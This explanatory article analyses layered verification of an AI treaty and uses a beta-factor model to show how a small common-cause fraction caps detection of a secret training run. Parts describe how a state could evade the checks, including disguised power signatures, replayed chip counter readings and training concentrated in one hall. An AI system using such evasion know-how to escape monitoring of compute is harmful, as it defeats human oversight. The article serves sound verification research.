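# How a small common-cause fraction limits detection probability in layered verification of AI treaties

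## How layered verification of an AI treaty is meant to work

Verification lets each party to an arms-control agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. Governments have relied on satellites, seismic stations and inspectors to verify nuclear agreements, and researchers now propose comparable checks for treaties on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these proposals focus on computing hardware, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. No single check is foolproof, so researchers usually plan to run several at once.

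A verification layer is a check, or a group of related checks, that could reveal a treaty violation without help from the other layers. How much protection the layers give together depends partly on how good each one is. It also depends on whether they tend to fail on the same occasions, which is easier to overlook.

### A treaty on declared training runs

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every AI training run above a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and to accept monitoring at their large data centres. One state then cheats by secretly training a large new model on thousands of chips over several months, in a data centre it declared was for inference (running finished models for users). How likely is the other state to find out?

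*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, sets out a similar reference case between the United States and China. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters must keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access when the evidence points to a breach. Daley describes the case as deliberately demanding. It applies only if each government values early warning of the other's progress enough to accept some monitoring of its own progress.

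The cheating state in the running example uses a site that everyone knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats violations inside monitored facilities as a separate problem from finding undeclared ones. Satellite images and customs records can help find hidden sites, but they help much less here because the open question is what the building's chips are doing, not where it is.

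### What each layer would observe

**Chip attestation** would take its evidence from the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how this could work. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software records what the chip runs, and the chip signs the record with a private key that the chip's owner cannot read or overwrite. The verifying state checks the signature and compares the record with the declaration. A signed certificate could show, for instance, which code and data produced a particular model. In the running example, the secret run should leave either a certificate that matches no declaration or a gap where certificates should be.

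**Power monitoring** is done from outside the chips. One use, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity the chips draw. Excess power use is a warning sign, as is declared work that runs unusually slowly.

Another approach is to detect the power cycle of training with a meter on the supply to a whole facility, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) do in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During training, chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference in their model has no regular cycle, because the mix of requests changes at every step. However, other kinds of work with a cycle similar to training's can set off the same alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead records the current that a chip draws during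 permitted work and flags later readings that depart from it.

**Inspections** put people in the building, where they might count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras, according to the *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Most of this work establishes which chips are present and whether anyone has interfered with them, but not what the chips compute. A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or serving one. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run. Without logs, inspectors in the running example would look for indirect traces, such as a disturbed seal or a moved sensor.

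**Whistleblower programmes** draw on what employees know. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. A programme could offer staff anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings with the verifying side, so that their own government could not easily cut them off. Wasil and colleagues note that people who report securities violations in the United States can already receive 10–30% of the resulting sanctions. A state planning a secret run would confine it to a small group of vetted people, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI automates more of the work.

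**National intelligence** covers satellites, human sources, intercepted communications and intrusion into computer systems. It does not need the consent of the suspected state. Several Cold War agreements, including SALT I and the INF Treaty, protected this kind of surveillance by forbidding the parties to interfere with it (Uppsala University, 2026). Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of one another's computing activities, which limits what unilateral methods can do. In the running example, a satellite image would show an ordinary declared data centre, so useful evidence would have to come from people, documents or networks.

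### What exists and what still needs research

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise finds that the vast majority of the approaches it surveys need years of research first, with physical inspections as the main exception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that those most useful for a treaty tend to be the least mature.

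| Layer | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Secure boot and related security features in some AI chips | Chips that resist tampering by a state that owns them; complete records of what they run |
| Power monitoring | Facility metering, which Ansari rates deployable for coarse detection | Tests of training detection at a real, large facility |
| Inspections | Long practice in arms control; MIRI thinks they could begin almost immediately | Agreed access; a way to see past workloads |
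| Whistleblower programmes | Working schemes in other fields | Evidence of how often they would succeed against a state |
| National intelligence | Established agencies | Evidence of effectiveness that other states could check |

Attestation is the furthest from ready. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and cite 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and AMD. Ansari writes that a related idea, on-chip meters that count a chip's operations, still requires research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to do this work, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature.

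Power monitoring is closer to ready, but the evidence for it is thin. Kimpson and colleagues tested their facility-level method on simulated traces, and Kimpson's current probe has been tested on one real chip. The difficulty with inspections is political. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site visits as established but invasive. The Uppsala review recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the primary layer, with inspections as a backstop. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras and seals in roughly this way at declared nuclear sites.

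Verifying a treaty signed now would depend heavily on inspectors, informants and spies. Those layers are available, but nobody has a good measure of how well they would detect a secret training run.

### Six layers and the case for redundancy

The most developed proposal for stacking layers is the one by Baker and colleagues. It has six:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
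3. analogue sensors, such as power meters, together with partial re-running of declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews of personnel;
6. national intelligence activities.

They call these layers "largely independent". They require each layer to cover every route to a violation, including a false declaration, an honest declaration of something forbidden, undeclared use of a known data centre, and an undeclared data centre. The running example involves undeclared use of a known data centre.

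Inspections are not one of the six layers. Baker and colleagues list inspections for undeclared clusters among their supplementary mechanisms, and elsewhere give inspectors supporting jobs such as checking seals on a random sample of devices. Other proposals give inspectors a larger role. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven. Four include both on-chip and off-chip verification, along with whistleblower protections and human intelligence. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a draft treaty text, lists inspectors, cameras, power measurements and on-chip mechanisms as possible methods for declared sites. Inspections can therefore reasonably count as a layer here, provided they could expose the secret run without relying on evidence from the chips' own logs.

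The purpose of having several layers is partly to provide backup if one fails. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. The layers also have different strengths. On-chip features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, external devices could be fitted to existing chips, and personnel-based methods need the least preparation.

Whistleblower programmes would produce evidence of their own and also make the technical layers harder to defeat. A state that wants to defeat chip attestation may need engineers to find a flaw or people to tamper with the hardware, and any of them could talk. Wasil and colleagues make the general case for layering by comparing the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another.

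The image applies only if the layers have holes in different places. The word "largely" in the RAND paper implies that some holes may line up, and the value of a sixth layer, or even a third, depends on how many do.

### What counts as a detection

A layer's detection probability is the chance that it detects a stated violation within a stated period. Comparing layers requires using the same violation and period for each. The period matters because, as Daley observes, a regime that detects a run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. In the running example, the period ends when training ends. The miss rate, *q*, is one minus the detection probability, so a layer with a 90% chance of detecting the secret run has a miss rate of 10%.

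An alarm from any layer counts as detection by the whole stack. The secret run escapes only if every layer misses it, which happens with the joint miss probability, *Q*. This rule is generous because a real alarm might be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues expect a verifier to ask for clarification before moving to investigations or penalties. But it keeps the arithmetic clear by separating the chance of an alarm from the dispute that would follow.

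The easiest way to calculate *Q* is to make the independence assumption: one layer's miss does not change the chance that another layer misses. Miss rates can then be multiplied. Take attestation, power monitoring and inspections, and assume purely for illustration that each misses the secret run 10% of the time:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Three fairly ordinary layers seem to give a 99.9% chance of detection. This would appeal to negotiators because nobody has to build a perfect sensor, and adding another layer can apparently reduce any remaining doubt. A figure as high as 99.9% would also carry weight in negotiations, since doubt of this kind has obstructed treaties before. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban while the United States asked for seven, and that both numbers were political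 judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

Multiplying the layers' miss probabilities gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. They don't if they share a common cause, which is a single condition that makes several layers miss the same violation. Someone with an early flight might set three alarm clocks, all plugged into the mains. A spare clock is good protection against separate faults, since one clock may have a broken buzzer and another may show the wrong time. But a power cut during the night would stop all three clocks and any spare on the same supply. Power cuts are rare, but three unrelated faults on the same night are usually much rarer. For the treaty, the equivalent of the power cut might be a compromised device on which two technical layers both rely.

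## Set a miss rate for each layer against the same violation

The three-layer calculation used a 10% miss rate for every layer only to show the arithmetic. For a real treaty, someone would have to defend each figure, and all the figures would have to describe the same violation. If one miss rate describes an undisguised training run watched for five minutes and another describes a well-hidden run lasting four months, their product is not the probability that either run would escape every layer.

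### What has to match

Miss rates can be combined only if they apply to the same violation, period, false-alarm rate and degree of concealment. In the running example, the violation is the secret run at the declared inference site. For illustration, we assume that the run lasts four months, and that the state knows how the verifier's methods work and tries to defeat them.

The period matters because some methods work well only at certain stages. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined undeclared data centres on the seabed, which they consider a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty. Satellite images would help most while a state was building or repairing such a site, because they could show activity at shipyards and by cable-laying vessels. Once the site was running, heat sensors would probably miss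 it outside shallow, calm water. The satellites' miss rate during construction is therefore weak evidence of their miss rate during the months of training that follow.

A detector can avoid almost every miss if it raises the alarm often enough, so a miss rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that estimates the probability that a chip is training a model and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold set by the user. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would not want to accuse honest customers. The same detector would then have a different miss rate for each user.

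False alarms also add up when an alarm from any layer counts. If three independent layers each raise a false alarm against an innocent state 1% of the time (an illustrative figure), at least one would do so about 3% of the time.

Concealment makes the largest difference to the published detection figures. Kimpson and colleagues used a simulation, while two other studies took readings from real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 traces of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari read built-in counters, such as those for power draw, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia chip. In all three studies, detection fell sharply against the hardest disguise.

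| Study | Evidence | Length of one observation | Detection overall or without concealment | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a data centre | 5 minutes | At least 96% | 27% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current supplied to one chip | 5 seconds | 94–100% | 48–88% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters built into chips | 30 seconds | 98.9% | 43–87% |

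Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest figure to 98–100% by adding a rule for the disguise that the detector had missed. They knew which disguise to target, but a verifier facing a state might not. The right-hand column is a better starting point than the headline rates because the treaty has to work against a state that is trying to hide.

### Gaps in coverage

A power meter in a declared hall has a miss rate of 1 against a run at a hidden site, so including it does not lower the joint miss probability. The same is true of chip attestation if the hidden chips never report to anyone, and of inspectors who may visit only declared buildings.

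Other methods have to cover hidden sites, and how well they work depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might fail below that. They also describe a catalogue of large data centres that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images. The catalogue covers facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and a state hiding a site would be harder to catch than a company that hadn't advertised one.

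Averaging across violations does not solve the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that attestation, power monitoring and inspections each miss a run at a declared site 10% of the time and a run at a hidden site every time. Suppose also that the two kinds of site are equally likely. If the layers fail independently at the declared site, the overall chance of a miss is:

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5005, or about 50%.

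An analyst who averaged each layer's miss rate first would get 55% for each, and multiplying the three averages would give a joint miss probability of about 17%. That is far too low, because all three layers fail together whenever the site is hidden. Even the 50% figure is of limited use, since the cheating state chooses the site and has every reason to choose the one where the layers do not work. It is better to calculate a joint miss probability for each violation and publish them side by side.

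A layer with a coverage gap would miss the violation every time, even if all its equipment worked perfectly and nobody interfered with it. A common cause, by contrast, defeats layers that would otherwise have had a chance of detecting the violation. Separating the layers' equipment or staff can help against common causes, but only a layer that reaches the hidden site can close a coverage gap.

### Power monitoring: rates from a simulation

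Kimpson and colleagues' October 2026 study gives the most useful figures for power monitoring because it covers a whole facility and an operator who is trying to evade detection. They generated 200 five-minute power traces of a data centre running a large training job and 200 of the same data centre running inference instead. Both sets included smaller training jobs in the background. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the traces without the large job would trigger an alarm.

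Without concealment, the detector caught at least 96% of the training traces, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. The researchers tried eight kinds of concealment at a total of 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of traces in 43 of them. The strongest concealment they found, a variant they tested separately, hid up to 73% of five-minute windows.

A verifier would watch for much longer than five minutes, so they also simulated 200 day-long runs under this strongest concealment. A second test combined evidence from successive windows and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. It flagged 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end of the day. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training job, it raised three false alarms, consistent with the intended rate.

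The 96% and 87% figures differ in the period observed and the false-alarm rate as well as in concealment, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of concealment alone. For the running example, 87% is the better guide because the cheating state is trying to hide, and it gives a miss rate of 13%.

In tests on a small language model, the strongest concealment needed 93% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same result. A state in a hurry or short of chips might settle for concealment that is easier to detect.

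All of these rates come from synthetic data. The simulated training load follows a published model whose settings come from measurements of chips and data centres, but nobody has checked the model quantitatively against a real facility because the measurements needed are proprietary. The simulated inference load has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves from the known behaviour of inference systems and did not compare it with measured power traces. If real inference looks more like training than their model assumes, the verifier will have to accept either more false alarms or more misses.

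The false-alarm rate is a particular worry. The researchers gave three related detectors five loads that mimicked the rhythm of training without training a model, and every detector flagged at least 97% of the traces for each load. A real data centre might run some of these loads for innocent reasons. The real measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp are some evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but such a trace is much easier to find with a probe on one chip than with a meter on a whole building. Even a good detector would show only that training was probably under way. Power readings put a weak limit on how much hidden computing took place, which is the subject of a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

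### Why repeated looks cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to work out a longer period's miss rate from a shorter one. A day contains 288 five-minute windows. If the strongest concealment hides 73% of windows, and each window is a fresh and independent chance of detection, the chance of escaping all day is:

0.73²⁸⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

That would make escape practically impossible. In the simulation, 13% of the 200 runs, or 26, survived the day.

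The comparison is not exact because the two tests used different false-alarm rates, 1% per window and 0.1% per run, and a stricter test catches fewer runs. But the verifier could not keep the looser threshold and act on the first alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate in each of 288 independent windows, about 94% of innocent facilities would set off at least one alarm on any given day.

The results differ mainly because the windows were not independent. Each simulated run kept the same basic rhythm and background load all day, so a run that was hard to detect at nine in the morning was still hard to detect at noon. The 73% is an average over runs that the detector caught fairly often and runs that it hardly ever caught. In 15 of the 200 runs, it flagged 2% of windows or fewer, which is close to the 1% it would flag with no large training job.

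A longer test does little to catch runs like these. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that for 25 of the runs the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would never flag them. If that pattern held for four months, the miss rate would fall only from 13% to 12.5%. This extrapolates from a one-day simulation, and a real run's rhythm might change as engineers adjusted it.

Another form of concealment in the same study hid 55% of windows, compared with 73%, and the test caught every one of those runs within six hours. Even the runs that were hardest to detect set off alarms several times as often as an innocent facility would, so the evidence kept growing. This could not have been predicted from the average miss rate per window, because detection depended on whether the misses were spread across all the runs or concentrated in a few.

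It is better to estimate the miss rate for the whole period directly, as the day-long test did. The same caution applies to readings from many chips in the same building, since one disguise could affect them all.

### Inspections: chance misses and deception

There are no comparable trials of inspectors looking for secret training, but part of their miss rate can be calculated from the share of halls they visit. If they visit only some, they may miss the ones where the training is happening.

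Suppose a state has *N* declared halls, uses *v* of them for the secret run, and inspectors choose *n* at random. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, there are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples. Of these, C(*N* − *v*, *n*) contain no hall used for the secret run. The chance that the sample misses the violation completely is therefore:

C(*N* − *v*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

Take 50 halls, of which five are in violation, and 20 inspections. These numbers are illustrative. The calculation is easier to follow by taking the five halls one at a time. The first has a 30 in 50 chance of being outside the sample. If it is outside, 29 of the remaining 49 places are also outside, and so on:

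30/50 × 29/49 × 28/48 × 27/47 × 26/46 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%.

The result depends heavily on how widely the state spreads the run. With the same 20 inspections, the chances are:

| Halls used for the secret run | Chance that the sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

A state that could fit the run into a single large hall would probably escape detection, at least in one round of visits. An inspection plan should therefore start from the smallest number of halls that could hold the violation.

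The formula assumes that the state cannot predict which halls the inspectors will choose or move the work before they arrive. It also assumes that inspectors recognise the violation whenever they enter the right hall. They may not, since training and inference look much the same from the aisle. If the state has a 10% chance of fooling them (another illustrative figure), the overall miss rate depends on how the deception works. If each hall is a separate 10% gamble, the miss rate rises from 6.7% to 9.7%. If one trick works in every hall or in none, it rises to 16%:

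0.067 + 0.933 × 0.10 ≈ 0.16.

Repeating the inspections would reduce only part of the miss rate. Because the inspectors choose halls at random each time, a second sample of 20 would cut the chance of missing the violation through bad luck to about 0.5%. But if the same trick still fooled them, the overall miss rate would be about 10.4%, and further visits could not bring it below 10%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's workload gives some idea of how many visits are realistic. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, the Uppsala review by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts it at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of a little over two per facility. At that pace, a data centre would receive less than one visit on average during a four-month run.

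The inspections they propose would follow an anomaly, a request from a state or a routine schedule for the most important facilities, which is also not quite random sampling. The sampling formula does not apply to an inspection that follows an alarm. If inspectors visit a site only after power monitoring has flagged it, they cannot catch a run that power monitoring missed. Such visits may confirm a violation, but only routine or random visits can count as a separate layer.

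### Chip attestation: an assumed rate

There appears to be no published measurement of how often chip attestation would detect a violation by a state. A security test on today's chips would be weak evidence about chips designed for a treaty, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that tamper-proof chips are one to five years away. Any miss rate for this layer is therefore an assumption and should come with the chip type and date it applies to.

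Rahman and Tajdari's study is the closest evidence, although it tests a detector that reads a chip's counters rather than a signed record of what the chip ran. Over all the workloads, including disguised ones, the detector missed 1.1% of training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Against a state, these results hold only if the hardware prevents the owner from altering the counters or sending false readings. An owner who could send false readings might, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay the readings from permitted work while a hidden job was running, and no improvement to the detector would catch that.

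The miss rate for an on-chip layer therefore has two parts. If *p* is the chance that the state can falsify the records without being caught, and *m* is the miss rate when the records are genuine, the layer's miss rate is:

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*.

This gives a way to test an assumed figure. If *m* is Rahman and Tajdari's 1.1%, an overall miss rate of 10% implies that the state has only about a 9% chance of falsifying the records. That may be too low. Baker and colleagues cite several cases of individual researchers on small budgets breaking leading companies' security features, including a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop. A state that owned the chips would have far more money and time.

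The figure for *m* could also be too low. It would be between 13% and 57% for the hardest disguises, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the detector. On the other hand, the run in the example would need thousands of chips, and Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, though their largest test used eight.

Whistleblower programmes and national intelligence also need assumed rates, again for want of measurements.

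The calculation uses a miss rate of 10% for every layer because it is a convenient round number. For power monitoring, this is slightly lower than the 13% from the simulation, and for inspections it is close to the lower of the two results in the worked example. For attestation, whistleblowers and intelligence, it is only an illustrative assumption.

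## Calculate the joint miss probability with and without a common cause

If three layers each miss 10% of the time and fail independently, the joint miss probability is 0.1%. Allowing for a common cause requires the common-cause fraction, β, which is the share of one layer's misses that come from a cause defeating all the layers at once. If β is 5%, then one in every 20 times that power monitoring misses the secret run, the cause also defeats attestation and inspections. The other 19 misses are independent, so another layer may still detect the run.

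The examples assume equal layers and a common cause that affects all of them. The calculation is longer when layers are unequal or a common cause affects only some of them, and choosing a realistic β for a treaty is a separate problem. Values of *q* and β without a named source are illustrative assumptions.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers met the same difficulty in the 1970s. A reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, so that if one fails, another can do its job. Apostolakis pointed out in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (1975) that most reliability analyses of the time counted only the chance failures of individual channels. In those analyses, engineers could bring the calculated reliability as close to 100% as they wanted by adding channels.

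Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974) addressed the problem of redundant systems failing together. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, credits Fleming with the beta-factor model and dates it to 1975. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 handbook that Fleming co-wrote, identifies the beta-factor model as the first that analysts applied to common-cause events in practical risk studies. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* calls it the most commonly used model of its kind.

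The model assumes that a constant fraction of each component's failures comes from a common cause, and that this cause disables every component in the group whenever it occurs. It therefore excludes causes that disable only some components, such as two out of three, although operating records from nuclear plants show that these occur. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook, the model is still reasonably accurate, and only slightly pessimistic, for up to about three or four redundant components. Beyond that number it generally overstates the chance of total failure, so the results for five layers are probably too pessimistic.

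The model suits a treaty mainly because it needs little data. Stott and colleagues note that it has only one common-cause parameter, and that rival models become hard to use when failure data are sparse. Nobody has a record of AI treaty violations that several layers missed, so that parameter has to be guessed, and a model with four or five parameters would require four or five guesses.

### Deriving the formula

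Take *n* layers, each with a miss rate of *q*. Let *c* be the probability that the common cause is present for a given violation.

The common cause accounts for a fraction β of one layer's misses, and that layer misses with probability *q*. Because the layer always misses when the cause is present, the probability of the cause is simply:

*c* = β*q*.

With probability 1 − *c*, the cause is absent. Each layer can still miss for its own reasons, with a probability that we call *r*. A layer's overall miss rate has to equal the shared part plus the separate part:

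*q* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

Rearranging gives the separate miss probability:

*r* = (*q* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

All *n* layers miss the violation either because the common cause is present or because it is absent and every layer has a separate miss. The joint miss probability is therefore:

*Q* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ.

The independence assumption now applies only in the last term, where the formula multiplies together the probabilities of misses that don't share a cause. The formula has the same structure as the earlier average over declared and hidden sites.

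The formula gives the expected results in three special cases. With one layer, *Q* equals *q*. If β is zero, *Q* equals *q*ⁿ, the product for independent layers. If β is 100%, every miss is shared, so *Q* equals *q* however many layers there are.

Engineers often use a shorter version:

*Q* ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

This approximation replaces *r* with (1 − β)*q*, which is almost the same when *c* is small. The result is always slightly too low, but for the values used here the error is far smaller than the uncertainty in β.

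In both versions, adding layers shrinks the term with the exponent towards zero but leaves *c* unchanged. The joint miss probability *Q* can therefore never fall below β*q*, and the detection probability can never rise above 1 − β*q*.

Apostolakis reached the same conclusion with a different model, in which fatal shocks such as earthquakes and explosions strike at random and destroy every channel. Adding channels cannot raise the system's reliability above its chance of avoiding such a shock. Half a century later, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper, makes the same point.

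### One case line by line

Suppose three layers each miss the secret run 10% of the time, and 5% of each layer's misses come from the common cause. The calculation goes as follows:

- Common cause present: *c* = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.
- Separate miss by one layer: *r* = (0.100 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) = 0.095 / 0.995 ≈ 0.0955.
- Separate misses by all three layers: *r*³ ≈ 0.000870.
- Common cause absent and all three layers miss: 0.995 × 0.000870 ≈ 0.000866.
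- Joint miss probability: *Q* ≈ 0.005 + 0.000866 ≈ 0.00587, or 0.587%.

The shorter version gives 0.005 + 0.095³ ≈ 0.00586.

Including the common cause lowers the detection probability from 99.9%, which assumed the layers fail independently, to 99.4%. That half-point drop makes the cheating state almost six times as likely to escape detection.

Suppose there are 100,000 secret runs under the same conditions. Each layer misses 10,000 of them. In 500 of those cases the common cause is present, so all three layers miss the run. Of the remaining 99,500 runs, about 87 escape because all three layers happen to miss them independently. The total is about 587 escapes, compared with 100 if the layers had been fully independent.

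A fourth layer would cut the 87 to about eight, and a fifth would cut it to about one, but neither would reduce the 500. The common cause accounts for 85% of the escapes with three layers and nearly all of them with five. Jones observes the same pattern in highly redundant engineering systems, which rarely fail completely and usually do so because of a common cause.

### Three, four and five layers

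The table shows the joint miss probability when each layer has a miss rate of 10%.

| Common-cause fraction (β) | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | Floor | Cap on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.100% | 0.010% | 0.001% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.197% | 0.110% | 0.101% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.294% | 0.209% | 0.201% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 0.587% | 0.508% | 0.501% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
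| 10% | 1.074% | 1.007% | 1.001% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

A common-cause fraction (β) of 1% nearly doubles the joint miss probability of three layers, and makes that of five layers about 100 times as high as it would be if the layers were independent. Five layers with a β of 1% have a slightly higher joint miss probability than three independent layers.

The benefit of extra layers also shrinks quickly. Going from three to five layers cuts the joint miss probability by 99% if the layers are independent, but by only about 15%, from 0.587% to 0.501%, with a β of 5%. Most of that 15% comes from the fourth layer, and the fifth catches only seven more violations in 100,000.

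The effect is not specific to a 10% miss rate. Three layers that each have the 13% miss rate from the power-monitoring simulation would have a joint miss probability of 0.22% if they were independent, but 0.84% with a β of 5%.

Every row of the table keeps a single layer's miss rate at 10%, so a row with a lower β has fewer shared misses but more separate ones. The table therefore does not forecast what happens when a verifier removes a common cause. Rausand calls this behaviour of the model strange, since an effort to remove common causes should not make separate failures more likely. A variant called the C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing common-cause failures as a fraction of the separate failures, so that removing some common-cause failures lowers the total.

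If the verifier in the worked case eliminated the common cause and nothing else changed, each layer's miss rate would fall from 10% to about 9.5%. The joint miss probability would then be 0.087%, slightly below the 0.1% in the top row.

### What changes with better layers

Layers that miss less often lower the floor on the joint miss probability, but assuming independence then understates that probability by a larger factor. The next table keeps β at 5% and compares the joint miss probability with and without the common cause.

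| Miss rate of each layer | Layers | Escapes if independent | Escapes with β = 5% | How many times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 170 | 6 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 197 | 51 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 501 |
| 5% | 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 383 | 21 |
| 5% | 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 399 | 401 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 400 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,997 | 501 |
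| 1% | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 5 million |

The gap grows because each additional layer multiplies the independent figure by *q* but leaves the floor unchanged. Each extra layer makes the gap about ten times as wide when *q* is 10% and about 100 times as wide when *q* is 1%. A proposal with many excellent layers will therefore tend to have the most exaggerated claim, even though it may also offer the best protection.

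The table holds β at 5% as the layers improve, so making a layer ten times as good also makes the common cause ten times as rare. This assumption may be too optimistic. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, warns that common faults could be different in kind from the faults that affect a single component. In the worst case, engineers could put a lot of work into each component and hardly reduce common-cause failures. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

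For a treaty, the worst case might be a state that feeds false readings to both chip attestation and power monitoring, which better detection software would not prevent. If the chance of this deception stays at 0.5% while each layer's overall miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, the common-cause fraction β rises from 5% to 50%. The shared contribution to the joint miss probability then stays at 0.5% instead of dropping to 0.05%. An analyst who lowers the assumed miss rates should check whether shared misses also fall before reusing the same β.

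### Where the floor takes over

For a given β and *q*, the floor overtakes the independent figure at a particular number of layers. To find it, set the two equal:

*q*ⁿ = β*q*.

Dividing both sides by *q* and taking logarithms gives:

*n* = 1 + ln β / ln *q*.

For a β of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, this is 1 + (−2.996) / (−2.303), or about 2.3, so the common cause becomes the larger contributor when a third layer is added. With two layers, the joint miss probability is 1.41%, of which 0.91 percentage points come from separate misses and 0.50 from the common cause. With three layers, separate misses contribute only 0.09 points, while the common cause still contributes 0.50.

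When the layers are better, it takes fewer of them for the common cause to become the main source of joint misses. With β still at 5%, this happens at 2.0 layers if each has a miss rate of 5%, and at about 1.7 layers if each has a miss rate of 1%. With just two very good layers, most of the remaining risk may already come from the common cause.

Apostolakis derived an equivalent formula and used it to explain an earlier calculation by Epler about the protection channels of nuclear reactors. Epler assumed that each channel fails by chance at a rate of 0.1 a year, that a common cause disables all of them at a rate of 0.01 a year, and that engineers test the channels every tenth of a year. Between two tests, each channel then has about a 1% chance of failing by itself, and the common cause has about a 0.1% chance of occurring. The takeover point is:

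ln 0.001 / ln 0.01 = 1.5.

The common cause therefore dominates in any system with two or more channels. Two channels have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing separately, while the common cause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. With four channels, the chance of four separate failures is 1 in 100 million, and the common cause is 100,000 times as likely. Epler came to seriously doubt the usefulness of a reliability calculation that considered only random events.

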